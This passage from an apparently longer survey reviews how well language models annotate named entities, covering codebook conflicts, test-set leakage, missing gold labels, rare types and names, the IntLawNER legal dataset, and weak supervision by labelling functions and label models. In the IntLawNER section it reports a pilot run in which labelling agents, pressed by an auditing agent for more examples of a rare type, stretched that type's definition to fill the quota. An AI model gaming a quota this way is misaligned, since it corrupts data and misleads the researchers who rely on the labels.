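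Results are better for sentiment. *NEPSEE* (2026), a Nepali benchmark from October, found Claude Opus 5.5 significantly better than the other systems at rating sentences on a five-point scale. With only three classes, three commercial models and two smaller trained models all scored about 0.87 to 0.90 macro-F1. The benchmark leaves out difficult cases because it contains only sentences on which two annotators agreed, and labeling sentiment doesn't require marking span boundaries.

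A new release does not necessarily fix the problem. *IntLawNER* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than Opus 4.6 on international law texts. A newer model may recognize more names, but it still has to learn which ones a particular project labels and where each one starts and ends.

### When the model's knowledge conflicts with the codebook

The fine-tuned Llama labelled "Permian" as a location in a CoNLL-2003 sentence that mentions "Permian cash prices". The Permian Basin is an oil and gas region in the United States, but the gold label is miscellaneous because the CoNLL-2003 rules put adjectives and other forms derived from names in that category. The same rule applies to "French" in the football sentence.

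Zhan and colleagues think wrong types like this one probably come from a conflict between what the model learned in pretraining and the annotation guidelines. The Permian is a place, so a person who had not read the guidelines would probably make the same mistake, but Llama made it after training on 14,041 sentences labelled under them.

The category names don't seem to be the main cause of the errors. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues replaced the four labels with the letters A to D, so the model had to learn each letter's meaning from the training examples. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. If the ordinary meaning of "location" caused many errors, removing the word should have helped more.

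The clearest evidence for the conflict comes from disease names. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, had GPT-4o label medical abstracts from the NCBI Disease Corpus, which divides disease mentions into four categories:

- specific diseases
- classes of disease
- modifiers, such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families"
- composite mentions, which name several diseases at once

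They started with a short prompt that named the categories, then added the corpus's guidelines. Next, GPT-4o compared its labels with the gold labels on five abstracts at a time and revised the guidelines to address the differences. In a final version, a human expert made the revisions, using the model's error report. The table shows F1 under increasingly lenient scoring:

| Instructions | Exact span and type | Exact span, any type | Looser span, any type |
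|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Original guidelines | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Revised by an expert | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o found diseases about as well with the short prompt as with better instructions (right-hand column). The better instructions raised F1 by 22 points in the left-hand column, mainly by teaching the model this corpus's disease categories and boundaries. Even the best result was well below 0.8, the lowest agreement between the corpus's human annotators.

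Some of the remaining errors are cases in which GPT-4o had a reasonable answer:

- **APC** is a gene named after a disease, adenomatous polyposis coli. The corpus labels "APC" in "APC gene" as a disease modifier, and GPT-4o tended to skip it. Kim and colleagues think that experts annotating the corpus today would probably label it as a gene.
- **"Tumor"** can mean a physical mass instead of a disease, and GPT-4o often left it out. The corpus follows a medical vocabulary, MeSH, that lists "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms.
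- **DM** stands for myotonic dystrophy in the corpus. MD would be the obvious abbreviation, but MeSH already used it for muscular dystrophy, so DM comes from the older name, dystrophia myotonica. It can also mean diabetes mellitus. Ambiguous abbreviations made up about half of the problem terms.
- **"Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes"** is one composite mention under the corpus's rules. GPT-4o marked only "Pfeiffer syndromes", as a specific disease.

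The last example is partly an omission, since two of the three syndromes got no label. The other examples depend on choices made for this corpus, which a model can't infer from general medical knowledge.

Adding rules to a codebook can improve labels in one category and worsen them in another. The expert's revision raised F1 for modifiers from 0.12 with the automatic revision to 0.51, but F1 for composite mentions fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Anyone who changes a codebook for a model should therefore recheck every category, including those the change was not meant to affect.

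*Goldsmith* (2026), which uses gold labels to refine task definitions, shows how much a simple instruction can leave out. Its first NER prompt was a few lines asking for the names of persons, organisations and locations. The final version excludes job titles and honorifics unless they are part of a name, and specifies that policies, courses, festivals and products usually do not count as organisations. A sensible reader might mark any of these unless told otherwise.

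Examples can have some of the same effect. In the German tests, five examples raised Gemma's exact F1 by about five points but its partial F1 by only 2.5. Brinner and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly taught conventions, such as whether to include "the" in "the European Court" or "Mr." in "Mr. Smith".

Written rules are not always enough, though. Under the Universal NER guidelines, annotators should label geopolitical entities as organisations instead of locations, but the models did not follow this rule even though it was in the prompt. People find the distinction difficult too. The White House, for example, is an organisation when it announces a policy and a location when a meeting takes place there. In the Korean data, agreement between human annotators was 0.95 for persons but only 0.44 for organisations. Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the task itself. *Enhancing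 LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this ambiguity from errors specific to the model.

The conflict also doesn't explain everything. A model that marks half as many Korean entities as people do probably isn't following a different but sensible rule. The large gains from fine-tuning on Japanese clinical text are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, since training can teach a model new vocabulary as well as new conventions.

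### An audit by another model

GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B labelled passages in 91 languages for the FiNERweb dataset. To check its quality, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2025) had a third model, Qwen3-235B, review 25 passages per language. Qwen judged 5.97% of the 66,329 annotations to be wrong. It also listed missing entities, equal in number to 6.12% of the annotations.

Golde and colleagues conclude that omissions are the main problem, but the margin is only 101 cases, with 4,062 missing and 3,961 wrong. The wrong cases also include real entities with an incorrect type, so fewer than 3,961 were invented. Qwen's ratings on a five-point scale point slightly the other way, with 4.05 for completeness and 3.99 for correctness.

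Some of the omissions may come from the program that processed the annotations rather than from the annotating models. It discarded any entity that did not appear word for word in the passage or that the model had listed out of order, which kept only 77.4% of Gemma's annotations. When spans from the two models overlapped only slightly, the program kept only the longer one.

Taken at face value, the audit implies precision and recall of about 94%, nearly double the scores in the Universal NER tests. The main reason for the gap is probably that FiNERweb has no fixed codebook. The annotating models could choose their own type names, and the merged dataset has about 235,000 of them. Labeling "Permian" as a location would count as correct because FiNERweb has no rule against it.

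The auditor was also a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the annotators. For example, the count of omissions would not include an entity that all three models overlooked. The audit is some evidence that the labels are sensible, but it cannot show how well they would fit a particular project's rules. Only 31.5% of the two annotating models' labels matched exactly, which suggests there were often several sensible ways to label the same passage.

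### Test sets in the training data

Researchers have used CoNLL-2003 for more than twenty years, and language models may well have been trained on copies of it, which could inflate their scores. Zhan and colleagues cite three earlier studies indicating that parts of some public datasets have leaked into training data.

Their own tests found little sign that the models relied on memorised answers. Eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, given five worked examples and no fine-tuning, had moderate scores on CoNLL-2003, far below those of the fine-tuned versions. The same was true on CleanCoNLL, a corrected edition whose finished labels are unlikely to be in the training data because users have to assemble it themselves with a script. A model that could reproduce memorised answers should have done much better on the original.

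Zhan and colleagues also count the experiment with the letters A to D as evidence against memorisation, but it is less convincing. A model that remembered which words were organisations could use thousands of training sentences to learn that organisations were now called A. Neither test covers the largest commercial models, which have more capacity to memorise, and neither estimates how many points leakage might add.

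New labels on old text offer a partial check for leakage. The Greek labels in Universal NER first came out with version 2, in 2026, and the models agreed strongly with people on them. The models probably had not seen those labels, though they may have seen the text. For someone planning an annotation project, the safest test is a sample of their own unpublished text, labelled by people under the project's codebook. This avoids leakage and measures accuracy under the rules the project will use.

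### Errors in the gold labels

Unlike leakage, which inflates a model's score, mistakes in the gold labels can lower it. Zhan and colleagues discuss an error in which Llama labelled "Super 12", a rugby competition, as miscellaneous. This counted as a false mention because the gold data has no label there. But the study's instructions include events in the miscellaneous category, so Llama seems to have followed the definition, and the gold label may be missing.

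Missing gold labels can be common in languages with fewer resources. In *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, Ehsan and Solorio (2026) searched three training sets for unmarked occurrences of names that annotators had marked in an Urdu dataset. They estimate that about 20% of entities had no label in the Urdu data, 11% in Sindhi and 7% in Shahmukhi, a written form of Punjabi. The figure was 60% for Sindhi organisations. The search ignored context, so it may have counted some words that were not being used as names.

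If a test set had the same gaps as the Urdu training data, a perfect annotator would score only 80% precision and 0.89 F1. For Sindhi organisations, precision would be 40% and F1 0.57. Ehsan and Solorio revised their validation and test sets by hand to avoid this problem.

Missing labels also distort comparisons between systems. A tagger trained on incomplete labels can learn to skip the same kinds of names that the annotators skipped, and it loses no points for this on a test set with the same gaps. A language model working from a prompt can't learn those omissions, so it loses points for finding real entities that the annotators missed. Part of the advantage of fine-tuned models in benchmark tables may therefore come from reproducing the annotators' mistakes, although the German and Japanese results do not show how large that part is.

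The usual remedy is to have a person check the cases where the model and the gold label differ. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), researchers split their data from academic articles into ten parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other nine. A master's student then examined every mismatch and decided whether the prediction or the annotation was wrong.

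Rechecking only the gold labels that the model disagrees with finds real errors, but it favours the model. Each corrected label turns an apparent model mistake into a right answer, while cases where the model and the gold label are wrong in the same way go unchecked. Checking a random sample of the labels they agree on would show how often both are wrong.

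## Are rare types and rare names covered?

Language models can often label a name that was not in their training data, because the sentence around it shows what kind of thing it is. Rare types are harder to label. When a type seldom occurs in the text, most of a model's labels for it can be wrong even if the model rarely makes a mistake. When a project defines a type in its own way, the prompt has to include the definition.

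A famous name can belong to a difficult type. In one dataset of international legal texts, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights counts as soft law, a category that covers only 2% of the entities and depends on whether a document is legally binding.

### Why models know less about rare names

In the classic study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were crude, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained the full answer.

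Kandpal and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of a training corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, so frequency seems to cause the difference.

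Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review the likely reasons models learn rare facts and names less well. A fact's expected influence on training is proportional to how often it appears, and later updates from common material can overwrite what the model learned from a rare one. Models also read text as tokens, and a rare name is usually split into several, which makes it harder to learn as a unit.

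In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) located every mention of an entity in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and then trained small models on the text. The models learned facts better from passages that used an entity's name than from those that referred to it indirectly. On one set of questions, they scored 66% when the two entities involved often appeared together, compared with 7.4% overall.

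Frequency can also push a model towards a wrong answer. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, repeatedly tested small models during training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early on, the models picked the country they had seen more often, which would be France. Next they favoured the country in a particular position in the question, and only later did they learn to compare areas. Evening out how often each country appeared in the training text greatly weakened the early bias. With natural frequencies, the bias faded but never fully disappeared. OLMo-2, an open model family with up to 32 billion parameters, went through the same phases in the same order, though some phases were absent for some tasks and model sizes.

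### Newer models store most facts but cannot always recall them

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. A model counts as storing a fact if it can supply the fact when given the preceding text of the Wikipedia article. It counts as recalling the fact if it can answer questions about it without that text, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there).

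The results for Gemini 3 Pro, comparing the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth, were:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

This is fairly good news for annotation, because a labelling prompt includes the text around the name and so resembles the test of storage more than a bare question does. Letting the model reason first may also help with obscure names, although Calderon and colleagues did not test labelling. However, even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages cover subjects notable enough to have a page, and many names in a hospital's records or a local newspaper do not meet that standard.

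Small models store fewer facts. Gemma 3's 1-billion-parameter version failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for its 27-billion version. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) similarly found that a model's total number of parameters predicts how much factual knowledge it has. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total was a better predictor than the number in use. The cheap models that are most attractive for labelling millions of sentences are therefore likely to cover the fewest names.

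Models also recognise some kinds of names much more often than others. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things, and counted a model as recognising one only if it gave a specific, correct fact that was not in the question. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, 40% recognised a working researcher, and 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rate for invented people was 2% or less, so guessing explains very little of the recognition.

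### Labelling an unfamiliar name from its context

Recognising someone in this sense is much harder than labelling them as a person. Li and Shi's questions had the form "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT", and anyone can tell that Wei Zhang is a person. Most annotation projects need only the type. Knowing about the individual matters when the types are finer, such as politician and scientist, and the text doesn't show which one applies.

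Ordinary benchmarks make it difficult to tell whether a model has used knowledge or context. In the sentence "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", the common first name and the verb both point to a person, so Llama may not have needed the broader pretraining that Zhan and colleagues credited for finding the name. The best of the eight open models they fine-tuned scored 79.7 F1 on GENIA, a molecular biology benchmark, against 83.8 for BERT-MRC. They attribute the weak results on GENIA to a lack of domain knowledge, which is doubtful because BERT learned from far less text than the newer models did.

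A Sanskrit benchmark gives more direct evidence. *Padārtha* (2026) compares names that occur in its training set with names that don't. Every system found the familiar names far more often. The gap was largest for models trained on the dataset, which suggests that they relied heavily on memorising names. Gemini still found 55.6% to 67.2% of the unfamiliar ones. (Gemini may have met some of them in pretraining, so this is not a clean test of names it had never seen.)

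The same benchmark contains 1,227 mentions in which a name has a different type from its usual one, as when "Washington" means the person in a text that mostly uses it for the city. The fine-tuned models gave these mentions a wrong type 27% to 33% of the time, at least as often as they gave the right one. Like the small models that preferred France to Brazil, they tended to choose what was most common in their training data.

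This probably matters for names coined after a model's training. Badhe and colleagues call facts of this kind the "New Tail" and report that models often fall back on outdated information about them. A completely new name may be easier. In "the patient was given 50 mg of quelvatinib", where the last word is invented, both the dose and the ending "-tinib", which many cancer drugs share, indicate a drug. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski's evidence that models process unseen names with the same mechanisms as known ones also suggests that models should recognize such a word as a drug name.

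An old word with a new meaning is riskier. A model trained before 2023 would have seen "threads" as a common noun but not as the name of the social network. It could probably recognize the name in "she posted it on Threads", but might well miss it in "Threads grew quickly last year". An annotation project on recent text can reduce this risk by listing new names in the prompt.

Context also helps less when the name itself is hard to read. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models with up to 12 billion parameters generally assigned lower probability to rare names than to common ones. A model could be more likely to alter an improbable name while copying it, which would lose the label in output formats that depend on exact copies. This is a guess, because *TailNLG* tested how well models turn database facts into sentences, not how well they label text.

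### When the type seldom occurs in the text

A type can be perfectly clear to a model and still get bad labels because there is so little of it to find. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 candidate phrases, of which 1,000 belong to the type. The model finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other phrases:

| | Belongs to the type | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
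| Model does not flag it | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 97,920 phrases, so its accuracy is 97.9%. But only 900 of the 2,880 phrases it flags belong to the type, so its precision is 31%. Accuracy is almost useless here because a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Counting the flags would also give nearly three times the true number of cases, although a researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count.

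In general:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of phrases that belong to the type, r is recall, and f is the share of other phrases that the model wrongly flags. If the type made up 20% of the phrases instead of 1%, the same model would have 92% precision. To reach 90% precision at 1%, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the other phrases instead of 2%.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because their creators often choose sentences with many entities. Even if the model behaves the same way, its precision will be lower in an ordinary collection, where the type is rarer.

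The false labels are fairly easy to correct, since a person can check 2,880 flagged phrases much faster than 100,000. The 100 missing cases are harder to find because they are scattered among 97,120 unflagged phrases, and a reviewer would have to read about 970 of these to find one. Estimating recall takes a lot of reading for the same reason. A random sample of 1,000 phrases would contain only about ten of the type, so one more or one fewer miss would change the estimate by ten percentage points.

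### A rare type with its own definition

*IntLawNER* shows what happens when a type is both rare and defined by a particular codebook. The dataset covers decisions of the International Court of Justice, resolutions of the UN Security Council and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Its creators, at the University of Geneva, built it in three stages:

1. Simple programs reduced 16,105 documents to 468,287 usable sentences and then to 12,000 candidates. They grouped the sentences by topic and gave priority to those with many entities and many different types. They also added 2,000 random sentences in which they had detected no entities.
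2. Four agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, chose 3,000 of the candidates and labelled them. One agent monitored which types were scarce, another selected and labelled sentences, another removed repetitive ones, and another audited the results. This took about 800 calls to the model and cost an estimated $140 to $240.
3. People reviewed the silver labels under the same glossary that the agents had used. They dropped 13 sentences and finished with 8,094 gold spans.

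The reviewers accepted 7,250 of these spans, or 89.6%, as the model had labelled them. They changed the type of 201, the boundaries of 289 and both for 29, and added 325 that the model had missed. These results and the kappa of 0.964 between the model and the reviewers look excellent.

However, this kappa covers only the 7,451 spans whose boundaries already matched, so it leaves out every missed entity and every wrong boundary. The types agreed on 97.3% of these spans. Given how common each type is, chance would produce agreement of about 24%, so kappa is roughly (0.973 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.96. Rare types have little effect on this figure because they contribute few spans.

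Macro-F1, which counts all of these errors and treats each type equally, was only 0.753:

| Type | Example | Gold spans | F1 of the silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 2, paragraph 4 | 3,026 | 0.942 |
| Treaty | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 1,641 | 0.910 |
| Resolution | Security Council resolution 1373 (2001) | 1,322 | 0.986 |
| Domestic law | the German Basic Law | 1,208 | 0.954 |
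| Case citation | Nicaragua v. United States of America | 622 | 0.572 |
| Soft law | the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development | 192 | 0.863 |
| Court instrument | the Rules of Court | 83 | 0.044 |

The agents labeled court instruments very poorly. They produced 282 labels of this type, but the reviewed data contains only 83, and just eight of these match a silver label exactly. Precision was 0.029. Court instruments make up only 1% of the spans, but macro-F1 would have been 0.87 without them.

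The glossary reserves "court instrument" for standing rules that govern how a court operates, and it classes a judgment or an order in a particular case as a case citation. Someone who had not read the glossary could easily call an order an instrument of the court, so the confusion is partly the familiar conflict between general knowledge and a codebook. Case citations are also more than seven times as common as court instruments, so if even a modest share of them are mislabeled, the errors can outnumber the real court instruments.

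The agents did have the glossary, though, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much better on court instruments in a later test, scoring 0.686 with the glossary and no examples. The test set contains only 18 court instruments, so the true figure is very uncertain, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval is 0.429.

The way the agents worked may explain the difference. In the log of a smaller pilot run, the auditing agent found only two court instruments in the selected sentences and told the other agents to find more. The next batch included a sentence chosen partly for "a court instrument (Order)", which the glossary explicitly excludes. The number of court instruments then grew from 2 to 15. The demand for more examples of a rare type probably led the agents to stretch its definition, although the log doesn't cover the full run. Projects that use a model to search for rare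 cases should check those cases separately, since false cases also count toward a quota.

Soft law has the opposite pattern, which is harder to interpret. The agents' silver labels scored 0.863, but Opus 4.6 with the glossary and no examples scored only 0.175 on the test set. The auditing agent's feedback may have improved the silver labels. Or the reviewers, who saw the silver labels first, may have tended to accept them in doubtful cases. If so, the 89.6% acceptance rate would overstate the labels' quality, and the gold standard would contain some of the model's own judgments. A second group labelling the same sentences from scratch could settle this, but the study does not report agreement between independent annotators.

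### Five examples against thousands

The researchers chose example sentences that put easily confused types side by side, which helped a great deal with some of these types. One sentence mentions a West African convention on small arms, a UN programme of action on the same subject and a numbered resolution. The convention is a treaty, while the programme is soft law because it isn't binding. Another example shows that a European Union directive counts as domestic law, which few people would guess.

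The table gives F1 for three of the language models and for two taggers trained on the dataset's 2,110 training sentences:

| System | All types (micro-F1) | Domestic law | Soft law | Court instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no examples | 0.793 | 0.604 | 0.175 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five examples | 0.873 | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.743 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 0.723 | 0.544 | 0.098 | 0.647 |
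| Claude Sonnet 4.6, five examples | 0.871 | 0.843 | 0.600 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | 0.822 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five examples | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.463 | 0.688 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.423 | 0.643 |
| Legal-BERT, trained | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.078 | 0.338 |

The test set has only 37 soft-law spans, but the improvement for Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to sampling chance. Its confidence interval was 0.03 to 0.35 without examples and 0.54 to 0.85 with them. Gemini's soft-law score fell slightly with examples, but it had started much higher. This suggests that the examples mainly corrected a mistake the Claude models shared about what counts as soft law.

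The trained taggers did well overall but badly on the rare types. Legal-BERT found almost no soft law, despite 140 training examples and pretraining on legal texts. A tagger learns a category only from labelled sentences, whereas a language model can also use a written definition and information about particular documents from its training. This difference is the best argument for using language models on rare types. The evidence from court instruments is much weaker, because there are only 18 test spans and the differences between most systems mean little. A set of simple text patterns scored 0.710 on them, about as well as the best models, presumably because phrases like "Rules of Court" hardly vary. For rare types with such fixed wording, patterns are cheaper and easier to check.

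People also have trouble with rare categories that depend on fine distinctions. Post, Bontempo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification*, had eight annotators label how events unfold in time. In their scheme, a cat scampering along a fence "in 10 seconds" is a Performance, while a cat eating "for thirty seconds" is an Endeavor. The annotators attended weekly training sessions, but in a practice round they were less consistent on minority categories, such as Endeavor, than on common ones. Some sentences needed as many as five rounds of annotation. A model's low score on a rare type may therefore reflect a definition that people can't apply consistently either.

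### How new are the types in zero-shot tests?

Some compact NER models accept any list of type names and need no examples. They learn from large datasets that language models or knowledge bases have labelled with thousands of types. Researchers usually test GLiNER, the best known of these models, on types that are supposed to be new to it, but Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) found in *FAMILIARITY* that many of those types appear in the training data. In three of the five datasets they examined, the labels included more than 80% of the types in seven common benchmarks.

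Golde and colleagues trained GLiNER on each dataset in turn. It generally scored higher on benchmark types that were in its training labels than on types that weren't. Among the types it had seen, F1 was 4 to 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in training mentions.

Exact overlap misses near-synonyms such as "corporation" and "organisation", so they also proposed a measure of how familiar a benchmark type is. It compares the type's name with every label in the training data, using vectors that represent meaning, and sets negative similarities to zero. Each label counts as many times as it occurs. The measure then takes the K highest similarities, with K normally 1,000, and averages them with the most weight on the highest:

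familiarity = (s₁/1 + s₂/2 + … + s_K/K) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

For example, suppose K is 3 and the benchmark type is "person". The training data contains "human" twice (similarity 0.8) and otherwise only "location" (similarity 0.2). Familiarity is then (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.07) / 1.83 = 0.69. A third mention of "human" would raise it to 0.8.

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the results were:

| Training dataset | Source of the labels | Familiarity | F1 |
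|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | Knowledge base | 0.563 | 0.287 |
| LitSet | Knowledge base | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| NuNER | GPT-3.5 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| PileNER | GPT-3.5 | 0.887 | 0.568 |
| AskNews | Extension of NuNER with news articles | 0.899 | 0.585 |

Familiar types can't explain the whole rise in F1. The datasets also range from 0.8 labeled mentions per sentence in LitSet to about 20 in PileNER, and a model that learns from sparse labels will tend to miss entities of every type. For individual types, the correlation between familiarity and F1 was only 0.30 to 0.52. Still, the evidence is good enough that a zero-shot score on common types shouldn't be used to predict performance on unusual ones.

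The measure also uses only the names of types, so "organisation" counts as fully familiar even if two codebooks define it differently. On the international legal texts, GLiNER scored 0.065 for treaties and zero for soft law. It received the type names without the glossary, and it can't mark very long spans, which particularly affects case citations. The large language models that were given the glossary scored between 0.55 and 0.82 for treaties with no examples.

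## Can wrong labels be found without human labels?

Comparing labels from several sources exposes many wrong labels, because sources that make different mistakes disagree. It can't expose a mistake that every source makes, and language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models labeled the same sentence pairs, and 9% of their unanimous labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

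### Labelling functions

A labelling function looks at an example and either votes for a label or abstains. Take the sentence "Komatsu raised its profit forecast on Monday":

| Labelling function | Vote on "Komatsu" |
|---|---|
| Is the name on a list of companies? | organisation |
| Is the name on a list of Japanese towns? | location |
| Does "in" come just before the name? | abstains |
| Prompt: "Does this name refer to a business here?" | organisation |

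The third function votes for location when it finds "in". Otherwise it abstains, because the absence of "in" is little evidence against location. Abstention lets people write functions that apply to only some examples.

A majority vote would choose organisation, but it gives an inaccurate function as much weight as an accurate one. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that weights each function's votes by its estimated accuracy. The system produces a probability for each label, so a classifier trained on the labels can give the doubtful ones less weight.

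### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A label model can estimate how accurate each labeling source is without the true labels. It treats the true labels as hidden variables and finds the accuracies that best explain the sources' votes. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers.

The simplest case has two possible labels and three sources. Suppose their errors are independent and each source is equally accurate on both labels. Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so a is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

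2 × (agreement rate of sources 1 and 2) − 1 = a₁ × a₂

Calling the left-hand side c₁₂, and doing the same for the other pairs, the solution for source 1 is:

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ is 0.48, c₁₃ is 0.32 and c₂₃ is 0.24. This gives a₁² = 0.64 and a₁ = 0.8, so source 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no human labels, gives 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3.

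Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that the sources are generally better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's model is more detailed because it estimates, for each true label, how often each source gives each possible vote. Fitting starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each source's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

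In Snorkel, learning weights for the labelling functions improved the final classifier by 5.81% over unweighted votes. Across six applications, classifiers trained this way came within 3.60% on average of those trained on large hand-labelled datasets. Weights make no difference where only one function votes, so they matter most when functions often label the same examples and disagree.

For named entities, the labels of neighbouring words also depend on each other. Lison and colleagues therefore combined their 52 labelling functions using a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden states are the words' true tags. The model learns how often one tag follows another and how reliably each function detects each tag. If the functions agree that "Del" begins a person's name but are split over "Bosque", the model can favour tagging "Bosque" as part of the same name. It still assumes that the functions'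 errors are independent given the true tags.

### When two votes are really one

Suppose two sources with accuracy 0.7 vote that a name is a person, and one source with accuracy 0.8 votes that it isn't. Before the votes, the odds are even. Each vote multiplies the odds by how likely that vote is if the name is a person, divided by how likely it is otherwise:

| Relation between the first two sources | Odds of "person" | Probability |
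|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 1.36 | 0.58 |
| One is a copy of the other | (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58 | 0.37 |

The best label changes from "person" to "not a person" because the copy adds no information.

The copies do more damage if the label model also has to estimate the accuracies from agreement rates. The two copies always agree with each other, and the third source agrees with them 62% of the time. With these rates, the formula in effect treats the copies' answers as the truth, giving the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third source 62%, although the third source is the most accurate.

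Exact copies are easy to notice and remove, but language models trained on much of the same text are more like partial copies, which are harder to detect.

### Many narrow prompts as voters

One way to get different votes from a language model is to ask it different questions. Smith, Fries and colleagues proposed this in *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), when models had difficulty with long, detailed instructions. To find spam among YouTube comments, they used ten narrower prompts rather than asking only "Is the following comment spam?" In separate prompts, for example, they asked whether the comment tells readers to do something and whether it mentions the commenter's own channel.

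For these two, "yes" counted as a vote for spam and any other answer as an abstention. A label model merged the votes, and RoBERTa, a smaller model similar to BERT, trained on the result.

The other tasks were finding spam text messages, which used 73 prompts, and deciding whether a sentence describes two people as married, which used nine. None of the tasks required marking spans. The prompts were translations of rules that people had already written as code for the WRENCH benchmark.

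Turning the rules into prompts made them broader but less precise. A rule that searched for "check out" found 45% of the YouTube spam and never marked a genuine comment as spam. A language model prompted to check whether a comment contained those words found 58%, including "Please look at my channel". But it also marked genuine comments such as "This Song is AWESOME!!!!", and only 76% of the comments it marked were spam.

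The table shows how well RoBERTa did after training on labels from each method. T0++ is an open model with 11 billion parameters, and Curie and Babbage are versions of GPT-3:

| Source of the labels | YouTube spam (accuracy) | Text-message spam (F1) | Married couples (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written as code | 94.9 | 92.4 | 37.9 |
| T0++, one direct question | 58.7 | 83.2 | 41.5 |
| T0++, narrow prompts | 92.0 | 91.8 | 62.9 |
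| Curie, one direct question | 52.8 | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Curie, narrow prompts | 77.7 | 65.7 | 41.0 |
| Babbage, one direct question | 78.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| Babbage, narrow prompts | 85.1 | 23.6 | 34.9 |

The paper's abstract reports an average of 19.5% fewer errors than with a direct question, while its introduction reports an average gain of 20.2 percentage points. The result depended on the model, which neither average shows. T0++ improved on every task, but all the GPT-3 versions did worse on the married couples task, and the smallest, Ada, barely changed on the other two tasks.

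Shared mistakes may explain part of this difference. For each pair of prompts, Smith and colleagues counted how often the two votes disagreed, were both right, or were both wrong. They published the results as heatmaps, with no summary number. T0++'s votes disagreed more and shared fewer errors. Babbage's votes were strongly correlated, and many prompts to Babbage and Ada got the same answer for every example, which made those votes useless.

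The T0++ results show that one model can supply reasonably varied votes if the questions differ enough. Current models follow long codebooks much better, so the method's advantage over a direct question is probably smaller now. Labelling the 4,571 text messages also took 333,683 queries, which cost about $73 with Curie, compared with $0.82 for the direct question. The method still depended on people, who had written the original rules after studying the data.

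### Do different models make different mistakes?

It takes less work to give several models the same prompt and use the majority label. This helps only if the models mislabel different examples.

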